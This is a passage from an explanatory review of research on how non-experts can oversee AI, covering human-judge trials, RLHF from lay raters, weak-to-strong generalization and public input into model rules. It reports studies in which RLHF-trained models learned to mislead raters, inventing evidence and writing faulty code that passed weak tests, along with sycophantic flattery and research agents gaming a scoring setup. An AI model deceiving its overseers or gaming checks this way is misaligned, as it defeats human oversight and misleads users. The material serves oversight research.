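| Model's answer, then online research | 74% |
| Model's answer and research questions, then online research | 73% |
| Online research without AI (10 people) | 73% |

The freelancers spent roughly 1,700 hours on research (5,088 answers at 20 minutes each) and did no better than if they had accepted everything the model said. The research questions didn't help, and they seemed to make results slightly worse among the first 67 participants. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

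People were also more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among the later participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A model's explanation contains many claims, most of them true even when the conclusion is false. Someone who looks up three of these claims and finds them all confirmed may trust the conclusion as well.

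That is plausible, but another explanation is possible. Perhaps the web pages people found contained the same misconceptions as the model, in which case anyone would have become more confident in the wrong answer. To separate the two, researchers could compare how people research the same questions with and without seeing the model's answer first. The group without AI is too small to settle it. It does hint that seeing the answer has a price, though, because its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. (Its two worst scored 50% and 58%.)

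Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which human judges did better with any such method than with "open consultancy", where a modern model argues for the answer it believes is correct. The later trial by Carro and colleagues didn't make this comparison, since its consultant also argued for assigned answers.

### Help that makes people agree with the AI

People who are no more accurate than a model could still improve on its judgements if they make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much room there is for such improvement. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, for example on whether an agent's plan was unsafe or an AI system was being deceptive. At least three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

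Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they were often right about different ones.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the top right-hand cell the *opportunity*, the share of items on which the human answer would correct the model. The bottom left-hand cell is the *risk*, the share on which the human answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one. An imaginary "oracle" that always knew whom to believe would fail only when both were wrong, so

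best possible accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Part of the opportunity may be luck. Suppose every item were a yes-or-no question and a coin replaced the people. The coin would be right on half of the model's errors, an opportunity of about 17%, and an oracle could reach 83% with its help. Nobody could use that opportunity, because nothing distinguishes the coin's right answers from its wrong ones. Not all of the items were yes-or-no questions, and people usually have better grounds for their answers than chance. But the opportunity is useful only if there is a way to tell when the person is right.

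Shi and colleagues tested many rules for combining a person's judgments with a model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and other settings, the best rule in each case still scored an average of 0.3 points lower than the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

The researchers also tested whether AI help made people better judges. In one form of this help, Claude Sonnet gave people up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. To discourage people from deferring to the model, they put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence.

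| | No help | Up to three suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where the model was right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong (catch rate) | 36.7% | 20.6% |

With the suggestions, people agreed with the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7%, so even an oracle could reach only about 72%.

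On a set of tasks about detecting lies, the model's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another suggestion was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion picked the right one, far fewer than if they had chosen at random. They couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so its reasons for the wrong answer must have been more convincing, or the wrong answer must have been more appealing to begin with.

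In the other form of help, Gemini divided each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. In theory, this saves people's effort for the parts where they are needed. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but the catch rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work.

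The fall in the catch rate matters most where a missed error is dangerous. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for agents without help, 81.2% with the suggested answers and 84.9% with the subtasks. They did, however, become better at recognising safe plans with help.

These figures compare groups of people who worked under different conditions, and Shi and colleagues say the figures don't prove the help caused the differences. Each form of help used only one model, so a different model might have done better or worse with the same method. Neither helper could search the web, which may explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with the suggested answers.

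*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the pattern. When people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. So AI help doesn't always make people worse at catching errors, though it didn't clearly make them better in this study.

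### Losing "I don't know"

A judge who can't assess an answer can still help by saying so, because someone else can then check it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit they don't know when AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model giving the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

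In the first experiment, people without AI said they didn't know, or left the answer blank, 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

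Some of the people with AI must therefore have given up their own right answers for wrong ones. This is worse than filling in blanks with wrong guesses, which would have left the number of right answers unchanged.

In the later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer in the last two experiments, where they were reminded of the payments before every question.

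| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| AI shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| AI shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked the AI for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and got more answers right (16% instead of 11% when they had to request the advice, and 14% instead of 7% when it appeared automatically). But they were still far less willing to decline to answer than people without AI, and this cost them money. In the last experiment, their answers came to an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI.

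Answering instead of declining can be sensible, because most AI advice is better than the advice in these experiments, and someone who expects it to be right 80% of the time should answer. The experiments don't show how people behave when advice is usually right, or when they care more about the question than they do about the colour of a turtle. But the result is still awkward for oversight, because several of the procedures in earlier sections need people to admit what they don't know, such as the interview that lets users answer "don't know" or the review that sends doubtful cases to a specialist. If seeing an answer on the screen makes people feel they know, those cases won't reach the specialist.

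### Keeping the judge independent

Defenders of AI help can reply that most of these trials showed people the AI's conclusion, when the AI could instead give them material to reach their own. The best evidence for this comes from Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had people check whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker got 87.7% right, and the majority vote of several people got 80.6%.

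People were nevertheless better than the fact-checker on the sentences it was least sure about. There were 280 of these, and on them people scored 71.3% and the fact-checker 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (The researchers picked the cut-off after seeing which ones worked best, so the gain may be slightly flattering, but a wide range of cut-offs gave some improvement.)

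They then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy when the verdict was right and lowered it when the verdict was wrong, even though people were repeatedly warned that it could be wrong. Showing only its search results and the passages it had selected from them worked better. When the fact-checker was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not fall (64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without). With this evidence and majority votes, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

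The benefit didn't last once the same pool of people had practised. They scored 82.7% individually without help, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the verdict, reasoning and confidence now made them do worse. That is partly good news, since practice achieved what the help had before. But most people can learn to check a sentence against a web page. The marketing manager would find evidence about a forecasting method much harder to use, and Jain and colleagues didn't test anything like that.

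Their results for debate were disappointing. In one of the nine versions, people saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The arguments didn't help them when the fact-checker was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and they may have ignored both. The debate had only one round and people couldn't ask questions, which may be why it had less effect than the COVID-19 debates.

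Another way to protect a judge's independence is to ask for their answer before showing them the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance, and Shi and colleagues suggest trying it for oversight. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched questions without AI were right 73% of the time and the model 75%. If their mistakes were independent, the two would agree on about 62% of the questions, and those shared answers would be right about 89% of the time. The true accuracy would be lower, because some questions are hard for everyone. An organisation could send the 38% of questions on which they disagreed to an expert. People who have already seen the model's answer will agree with it more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

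Human judges may be more useful than a second AI system for checking AI. Shi and colleagues found that people's mistakes were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Claude Sonnet's mistakes were with Gemini's (0.60). In the trial by Carro and colleagues, combining several people's separate verdicts also seemed to help. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, compared with 45.8% before it. Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

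Repeated checks also need to be independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly in each round of questioning. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time and three independent rounds less than 3% of the time. But the freelancers in the second study became more confident in wrong answers as they kept researching. If each check makes a person more inclined to accept the claim in the next, three rounds may be little better than one.

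It is also unclear how well any of these designs will work with much stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of four oversight games. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the model grew stronger, though debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and model.

One response, proposed in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is for models to work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade the judge. For example, two models might disagree about whether the marketing manager should trust the random forest. In a debate, they would argue about statistical methods, and the manager might choose whichever sounded more competent. If the models instead agreed that the answer depends on how well the random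 forest predicts the last five weeks, the manager could leave those weeks out of the training data and check the predictions against them.

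## Training models on feedback from non-experts

A marketing manager who approves a bad forecast makes one mistake, but a model trained on thousands of such approvals learns to produce the kind of forecast that managers approve. If raters even slightly prefer outputs with a particular fault, training can make that fault much more common.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

Suppose that on some kind of question, a model gives either a hedged answer that is right or a confident answer that is wrong, and that it starts out giving the wrong one 20% of the time. Raters who don't know the subject compare the two answers and prefer the confident one in 60% of pairs. In RLHF, the reward model, which learns to predict such preferences, scores the confident answer slightly higher. Training then favours high scores but keeps the model fairly close to its original behaviour. In the textbook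 version of the method,

new odds of a wrong answer = old odds × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)ᵏ

where *k* is how strongly the training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

| Strength of training (*k*) | Wrong answers if raters prefer them in 60% of pairs | Wrong answers if raters prefer them in 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
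| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Raters don't have to be very reliable. If they prefer the right answer even slightly more often than the wrong one, strong training can make the model right almost every time. But their feedback is dangerous on topics where they are wrong more often than right. Suppose raters choose the better answer in 90% of pairs on nine topics and in 40% of pairs on a tenth. They are right 85% of the time overall, but strong training could produce a model that is nearly always right on the nine topics and nearly always wrong on the tenth.

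*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one because the confident answer seems more complete. There is firmer evidence that raters favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in one of Anthropic's datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that optimising a model for such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

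### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

In an influential early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model's errors harder for people to notice. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles.

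Having people rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used stand-ins for human approval. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they observed that people wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests to check each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle.

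The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. The catch rates below cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Rise in people's approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
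|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

People approved more of the answers, but the model's accuracy barely improved. On reading comprehension questions, the model got better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong choice. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The students caught a smaller share of the faulty programs despite spending slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds instead of 540), so less effort doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

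Fluri, Chandna and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to 482 tokens each. In roughly 87% of cases, the shortened passage didn't give the model being trained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded.

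When Fluri and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study found that training barely helped. But they retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judging, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. The software also cut short about a third of the programming puzzles. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs explained most of the effect on programming.

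Wen and colleagues reply that they left out most of the passage on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents. This is a reasonable way to represent a rater's ignorance, but it doesn't justify hiding the same text from the model. Neither experiment tested the case that matters most for non-expert oversight, in which the model has the evidence and the rater doesn't. The original experiment withheld most of the evidence from both, and the corrected one gave it to both.

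One possible remedy is to collect feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight, so that raters judge an answer after seeing what might follow from it. A marketing manager who can't assess a forecasting method could easily rate a forecast after seeing the sales figures. However, simulated figures are useful only if they are more reliable than the manager's first impression.

### Who rates the models

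Experts with plenty of time are the most reliable raters, but Wen and colleagues considered them too expensive for large-scale training. They reported in 2024 that companies used crowdsourced comparisons to evaluate, train and advertise models, and that these often came from anonymous, untrained users who spent about a minute on each.

Ratings from a product's users may be riskier than ratings from paid annotators, because users judge answers to their own questions and may like it when those answers agree with them. Fluri and colleagues accept that commercial systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on users' feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users so much that it became unreliable.

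Developers can also replace people's ratings with automatic ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) mentions two such methods. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a model's feedback in place of people's preferences. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses a program to check the result, for example by running tests on code.

These methods avoid the layperson's blind spots but can have others. In the programming experiment, the automatic reward for passing two easy tests still favoured programs that failed harder ones. It is unclear how much the leading models now learn from experts, AI graders and ordinary users, because none of these accounts gives the proportions.

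### Students that outperform their supervisors

A strong model may be able to learn from a weaker supervisor's poor labels and then outperform that supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. A large model has already absorbed a great deal about medicine or programming from its training text, so the labels may only need to show it which of its abilities to use.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in the role of human supervisors. They trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a strong "student" on those labels. Another copy of the strong model, trained on correct answers, provided a ceiling for what the student could achieve. Their measure of success was

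gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, even when they contradicted the weaker model's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

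They also warned that their experiment might make the problem look easier than it is. The strong models' training data included plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. Future models may also predict human raters' judgments very well, which would make it easier for them to learn the raters' mistakes.

Later work has improved the scores on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a chat preference task and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% of it in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another promising method failed on coding.

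The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct answers, which a person supervising a superhuman model couldn't do. They sometimes exploited this, for instance by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Anthropic's own training data with Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of what the larger model knew, but so far there is little evidence that the gains carry over to commercial models.

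### Which errors the student copies

Whether a student can outperform its supervisor depends largely on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor labels yes-or-no questions and gets 10% of them wrong at random. The right answer is still the most common label for every kind of question, so a student that learned the pattern perfectly would be right every time. If the supervisor's mistakes are instead all on one recognisable kind of question, which it always gets wrong, the same student would copy every mistake and score 90%.

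Lack of expertise usually produces systematic mistakes. Marketing staff who think random test weeks are sensible will approve them in forecast after forecast. Collecting ratings from more of these staff would make the error look more like a rule.

Burns and colleagues found that students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must give the same wrong answer to at least 10% of the questions. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging if the trend continues.

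*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations for why the student outperforms its supervisor. Most involve a difference in how the student learns. The student may have greater capacity than the supervisor, train under tighter constraints, or stop training before it has fully absorbed the supervisor's errors.

Krestnikov (2026) tested random and systematic errors more directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training small language models from scratch on texts that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. A model that only reproduced what it had read would give the correct solution a score of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size tested gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%,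 and the shortfall below 50% came from differences in the length of the answers. In these tests, the models therefore partly filtered out random errors but not consistent ones. A large model that already knows the subject may resist a false rule better than these tiny models, which were learning it for the first time.

A supervisor's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful its labels are. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple class of student models whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The student's error is 3 in the first, where it can't represent the supervisors' largest mistakes and so doesn't learn them, and 6 in the second, where it can represent those mistakes.

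Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which supervisor is best for the student, because two situations can look identical in such data and still call for opposite choices. Some correct labels are necessary, but often not many, since they only have to resolve the differences between supervisors that affect the student. If the result holds for larger models, a developer with many lay ratings could spend a small expert budget on the questions where different groups of raters would teach the model different things.

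Other researchers have tried to reduce a supervisor's bias after training. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors that rely on misleading patterns, such as a background that happens to be common in one kind of picture. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident. This should help when the student is unsure about the mistakes it has copied, but could reinforce mistakes it is confident about.

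### From easy tasks to hard ones

Another approach is to train the model only on tasks that people can judge reliably, and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. Training would then use a marketing manager's ratings of a summary of last month's sales, but not of a forecasting method.

In a promising early result, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that training on easy questions gave 70–100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard ones did. The benefit sometimes shrank when the hard questions were much harder than the easy ones. They pointed out that easy data can work better than hard data if the labels for hard questions contain more mistakes.

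In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on easy problems to evaluate solutions, then used it to supervise a second model on hard problems. The method used human supervision on only the three easier levels of a five-level set of mathematics problems, but it worked better than some standard forms of training that used correct answers from all five levels. It assumes that the ability to judge solutions carries over from easy problems to hard ones more readily than the ability to find them.

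*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much weaker effects. It ranked questions from six sets of tests by how well thousands of language models had done on them, and divided each set into ten levels of difficulty. Models were then trained on one level at a time and tested on the others. Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the ones used for training. The benefit declined as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

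The training method may account for part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) includes a small comparison in which plain supervised fine-tuning on easy problems was the only method that didn't help with hard ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, helped most.

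Kordi and colleagues also measured difficulty for language models, which correlated only weakly with difficulty for people. School grade, for example, poorly predicted which questions the models would get wrong. The study's ten difficulty levels therefore don't correspond to what a layperson could check. But a set of questions that people find easy probably includes some that are hard for the model, so it should be more varied training material than it sounds.

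Even so, easy tasks can lack the feature that makes hard ones hard. For example, a manager might correctly approve random testing for an unordered list of customers. A model trained on many such approvals might still learn that random testing is always good and wrongly apply it to weekly sales, where order matters.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

For some questions, many people can rule out a wrong answer even though nobody knows enough to give the right one. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but still be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgments that an answer is wrong.

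Each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The organiser picks one of the *K* specialists at random and asks whether the right answer is in their field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones because the organiser chose the specialist at random.

Let *e* be the model's error rate, and let *s* be the share of these "no" cases in which the model had chosen the ruled-out answer. A model that is right can't have chosen it. A model that is wrong has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist will have ruled out that particular one in 1 case out of *K* − 1. So

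*s* = *e* ÷ (*K* − 1)

*e* = (*K* − 1) × *s*

If each question has four possible answers and a model chose the ruled-out one in 10% of cases, its error rate is 3 × 10% = 30% and its accuracy is 70%. Nobody had to know the right answer to any of these questions. But the result is only an average, so it doesn't show which of the model's other answers are wrong.

Ruling answers out provides less information than giving the right one, so the estimate needs more labels. To match the precision of *n* ordinary labels for a model with accuracy *A*, an organiser needs

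*n* × (1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ *A*)

For the model in the example, it takes about 386 of these labels to match 100 ordinary ones. With 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 7,100. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. They recommend combining the two kinds of label and giving more weight to whichever kind gives the more precise estimate.

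The estimate goes wrong unless every wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out. Suppose specialists volunteer answers to rule out, and mostly choose absurd ones that no good model would pick. If the model is wrong 30% of the time but specialists rule out its answer in only a tenth of those cases instead of a third, *s* falls to 3% and the model appears 91% accurate. Picking the specialists at random prevents this, but the problem returns if they can skip questions they are unsure about, because they will probably skip the most tempting wrong answers.

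Specialists' mistakes can cause the opposite error, making a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose there are four possible answers, and specialists wrongly reject the right answer 10% of the time when it belongs to their field but make no other mistakes. A model that is 70% accurate would appear to be about 64% accurate, and a perfect one about 90%. Specialists' fields may also overlap, and some questions don't have a fixed list of possible answers.

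Yin and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with real specialists. They generated the specialists' replies from known answers, so the replies contained no mistakes or hesitation. On a set of medical abstracts, the estimate from ruled-out answers was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. This confirms that the mathematics works in practice, but it doesn't show that cardiologists will reliably recognise what lies outside their field.

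Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to improve AI systems. Two existing programs that search for better ways to combine calls to a language model scored each design with the estimate instead of the correct answers. The designs they found did better than hand-made ones on three sets of questions. Yin and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the designs and reported whichever did better, so the results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The search changed only how the system used a language model, so it doesn't show whether ruled-out answers are good enough to train the model itself.

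## Deciding what to leave to laypeople and what to take to experts

The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts can't govern well without hearing from the people they govern. He compared the public to someone wearing a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. For AI, this suggests a simple division of labour in which laypeople set the goals and experts choose how to reach them. The marketing manager would decide that running out of televisions in December is worse than having too many left in January, and a statistician would choose a forecasting method to suit.

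Neither would need the other's knowledge, and the statistician has no special right to decide what the company should risk. But the division assumes that people can settle what they want before anyone works out how to get it, and that technical choices involve no value judgments. In the farm trial, however, methodological choices such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost largely predicted what the analysts later recommended.

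### How many false alarms is one tumour worth?

For example, an AI system might read mammograms and give each scan a probability of cancer. Someone has to choose the cut-off above which the clinic recalls the woman. A lower cut-off finds more tumours but also recalls more healthy women. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

| Cut-off | Tumours found | Healthy women recalled | Extra false alarms per extra tumour found |
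|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42 of 60 | 200 | |
| Medium | 51 of 60 | 500 | 33 |
| Low | 55 of 60 | 1,300 | 200 |

A radiologist could supply every number in the table, but the numbers don't show which row is best. That depends on how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to raise a false alarm. If a missed tumour does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, the clinic should recall a woman whose probability of cancer is *p* when

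*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Someone who thinks a missed tumour is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should recall women above a probability of about 1%. In the table, that person would choose the medium cut-off, because the low one adds 200 false alarms for each extra tumour it finds. An engineer who sets the cut-off at 50% because it seems neutral has in effect decided that missing a tumour is no worse than a false alarm.

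Although experts seem able to supply the table and leave the ratio of *M* to *F* to patients, patients need medical facts to choose a sensible ratio. They need to know whether a false alarm means a second scan or a needle in the breast, and how many of the extra tumours would have grown too slowly to cause any harm. The experts who supply these facts also make choices about ends, such as whether finding a harmless tumour counts as a success.

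Even the wording matters. Moving from the medium to the low cut-off can be described as 200 false alarms for every extra tumour found, or as eight more recalls for every hundred healthy women. The second description sounds much milder, although the change is the same.

Experts and laypeople therefore have to take turns. Experts prepare the table and explain what each outcome would mean for a patient. Laypeople choose a row, and experts then set the cut-off and check that the system's results match that row. If it recalls twice as many healthy women as expected, the choice should go back to the laypeople, because they agreed to a different trade-off. This takes longer than a vote or an expert's decision, so it makes most sense for settings that affect many people.

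### Asking the public to choose a model's rules

The developer of a general-purpose model makes such choices for everyone who uses it, and two companies have tried asking the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. They sought a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions.

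The resulting "constitution" overlapped with Anthropic's in-house rules in some areas and differed in others. Anthropic trained a model on it, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared that model with one trained on the in-house rules. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively, where the other model might refuse to answer.

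This shows that rules from the public can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public got what it wanted, because those tests measure qualities the researchers chose. A more direct test would show participants unlabeled answers from both models and ask which better followed their rules.

In 2025, OpenAI asked people to judge replies rather than propose rules. It then compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The later exercise, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), also involved about 1,000 people, who lived in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

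Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible replies to each. They ranked the replies, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time (chance would give 50% if this counts pairs of replies). Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

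OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the document. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

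OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company accepted a change on political content for broad audiences but did not accept proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica. The political case shows why a company might consider the public's views and still overrule them. A person can judge whether one persuasive letter is a good reply, but not what would happen if a model wrote a different one for every voter in a country. OpenAI notes that its study captured preferences about individual prompts, not these wider effects.

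The last step is weak because OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. OpenAI also measured how well a document matched people's rankings, but not how a released model's behaviour changed. The reasoning model that interpreted the Spec had learned from human preferences, which may have raised the agreement.

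OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public input. In October 2026, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and left more to the model's judgement. Hardly anyone objects to honesty or care in the abstract, so asking the public to approve such values would reveal little. People would have to judge what the model does when two of the values conflict.

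### Choosing between experts you can't judge

Once people have decided what they want, they may receive conflicting advice on how to get it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none worth relying on. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses is in a similar position but can still find out whether each was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for equivalents when the dispute is over specialist knowledge, and considers five kinds of evidence:

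- the arguments each expert makes and their replies to each other
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including their qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
- their track records

Goldman was writing about people, but the experiments on AI advice bear on most of the list.

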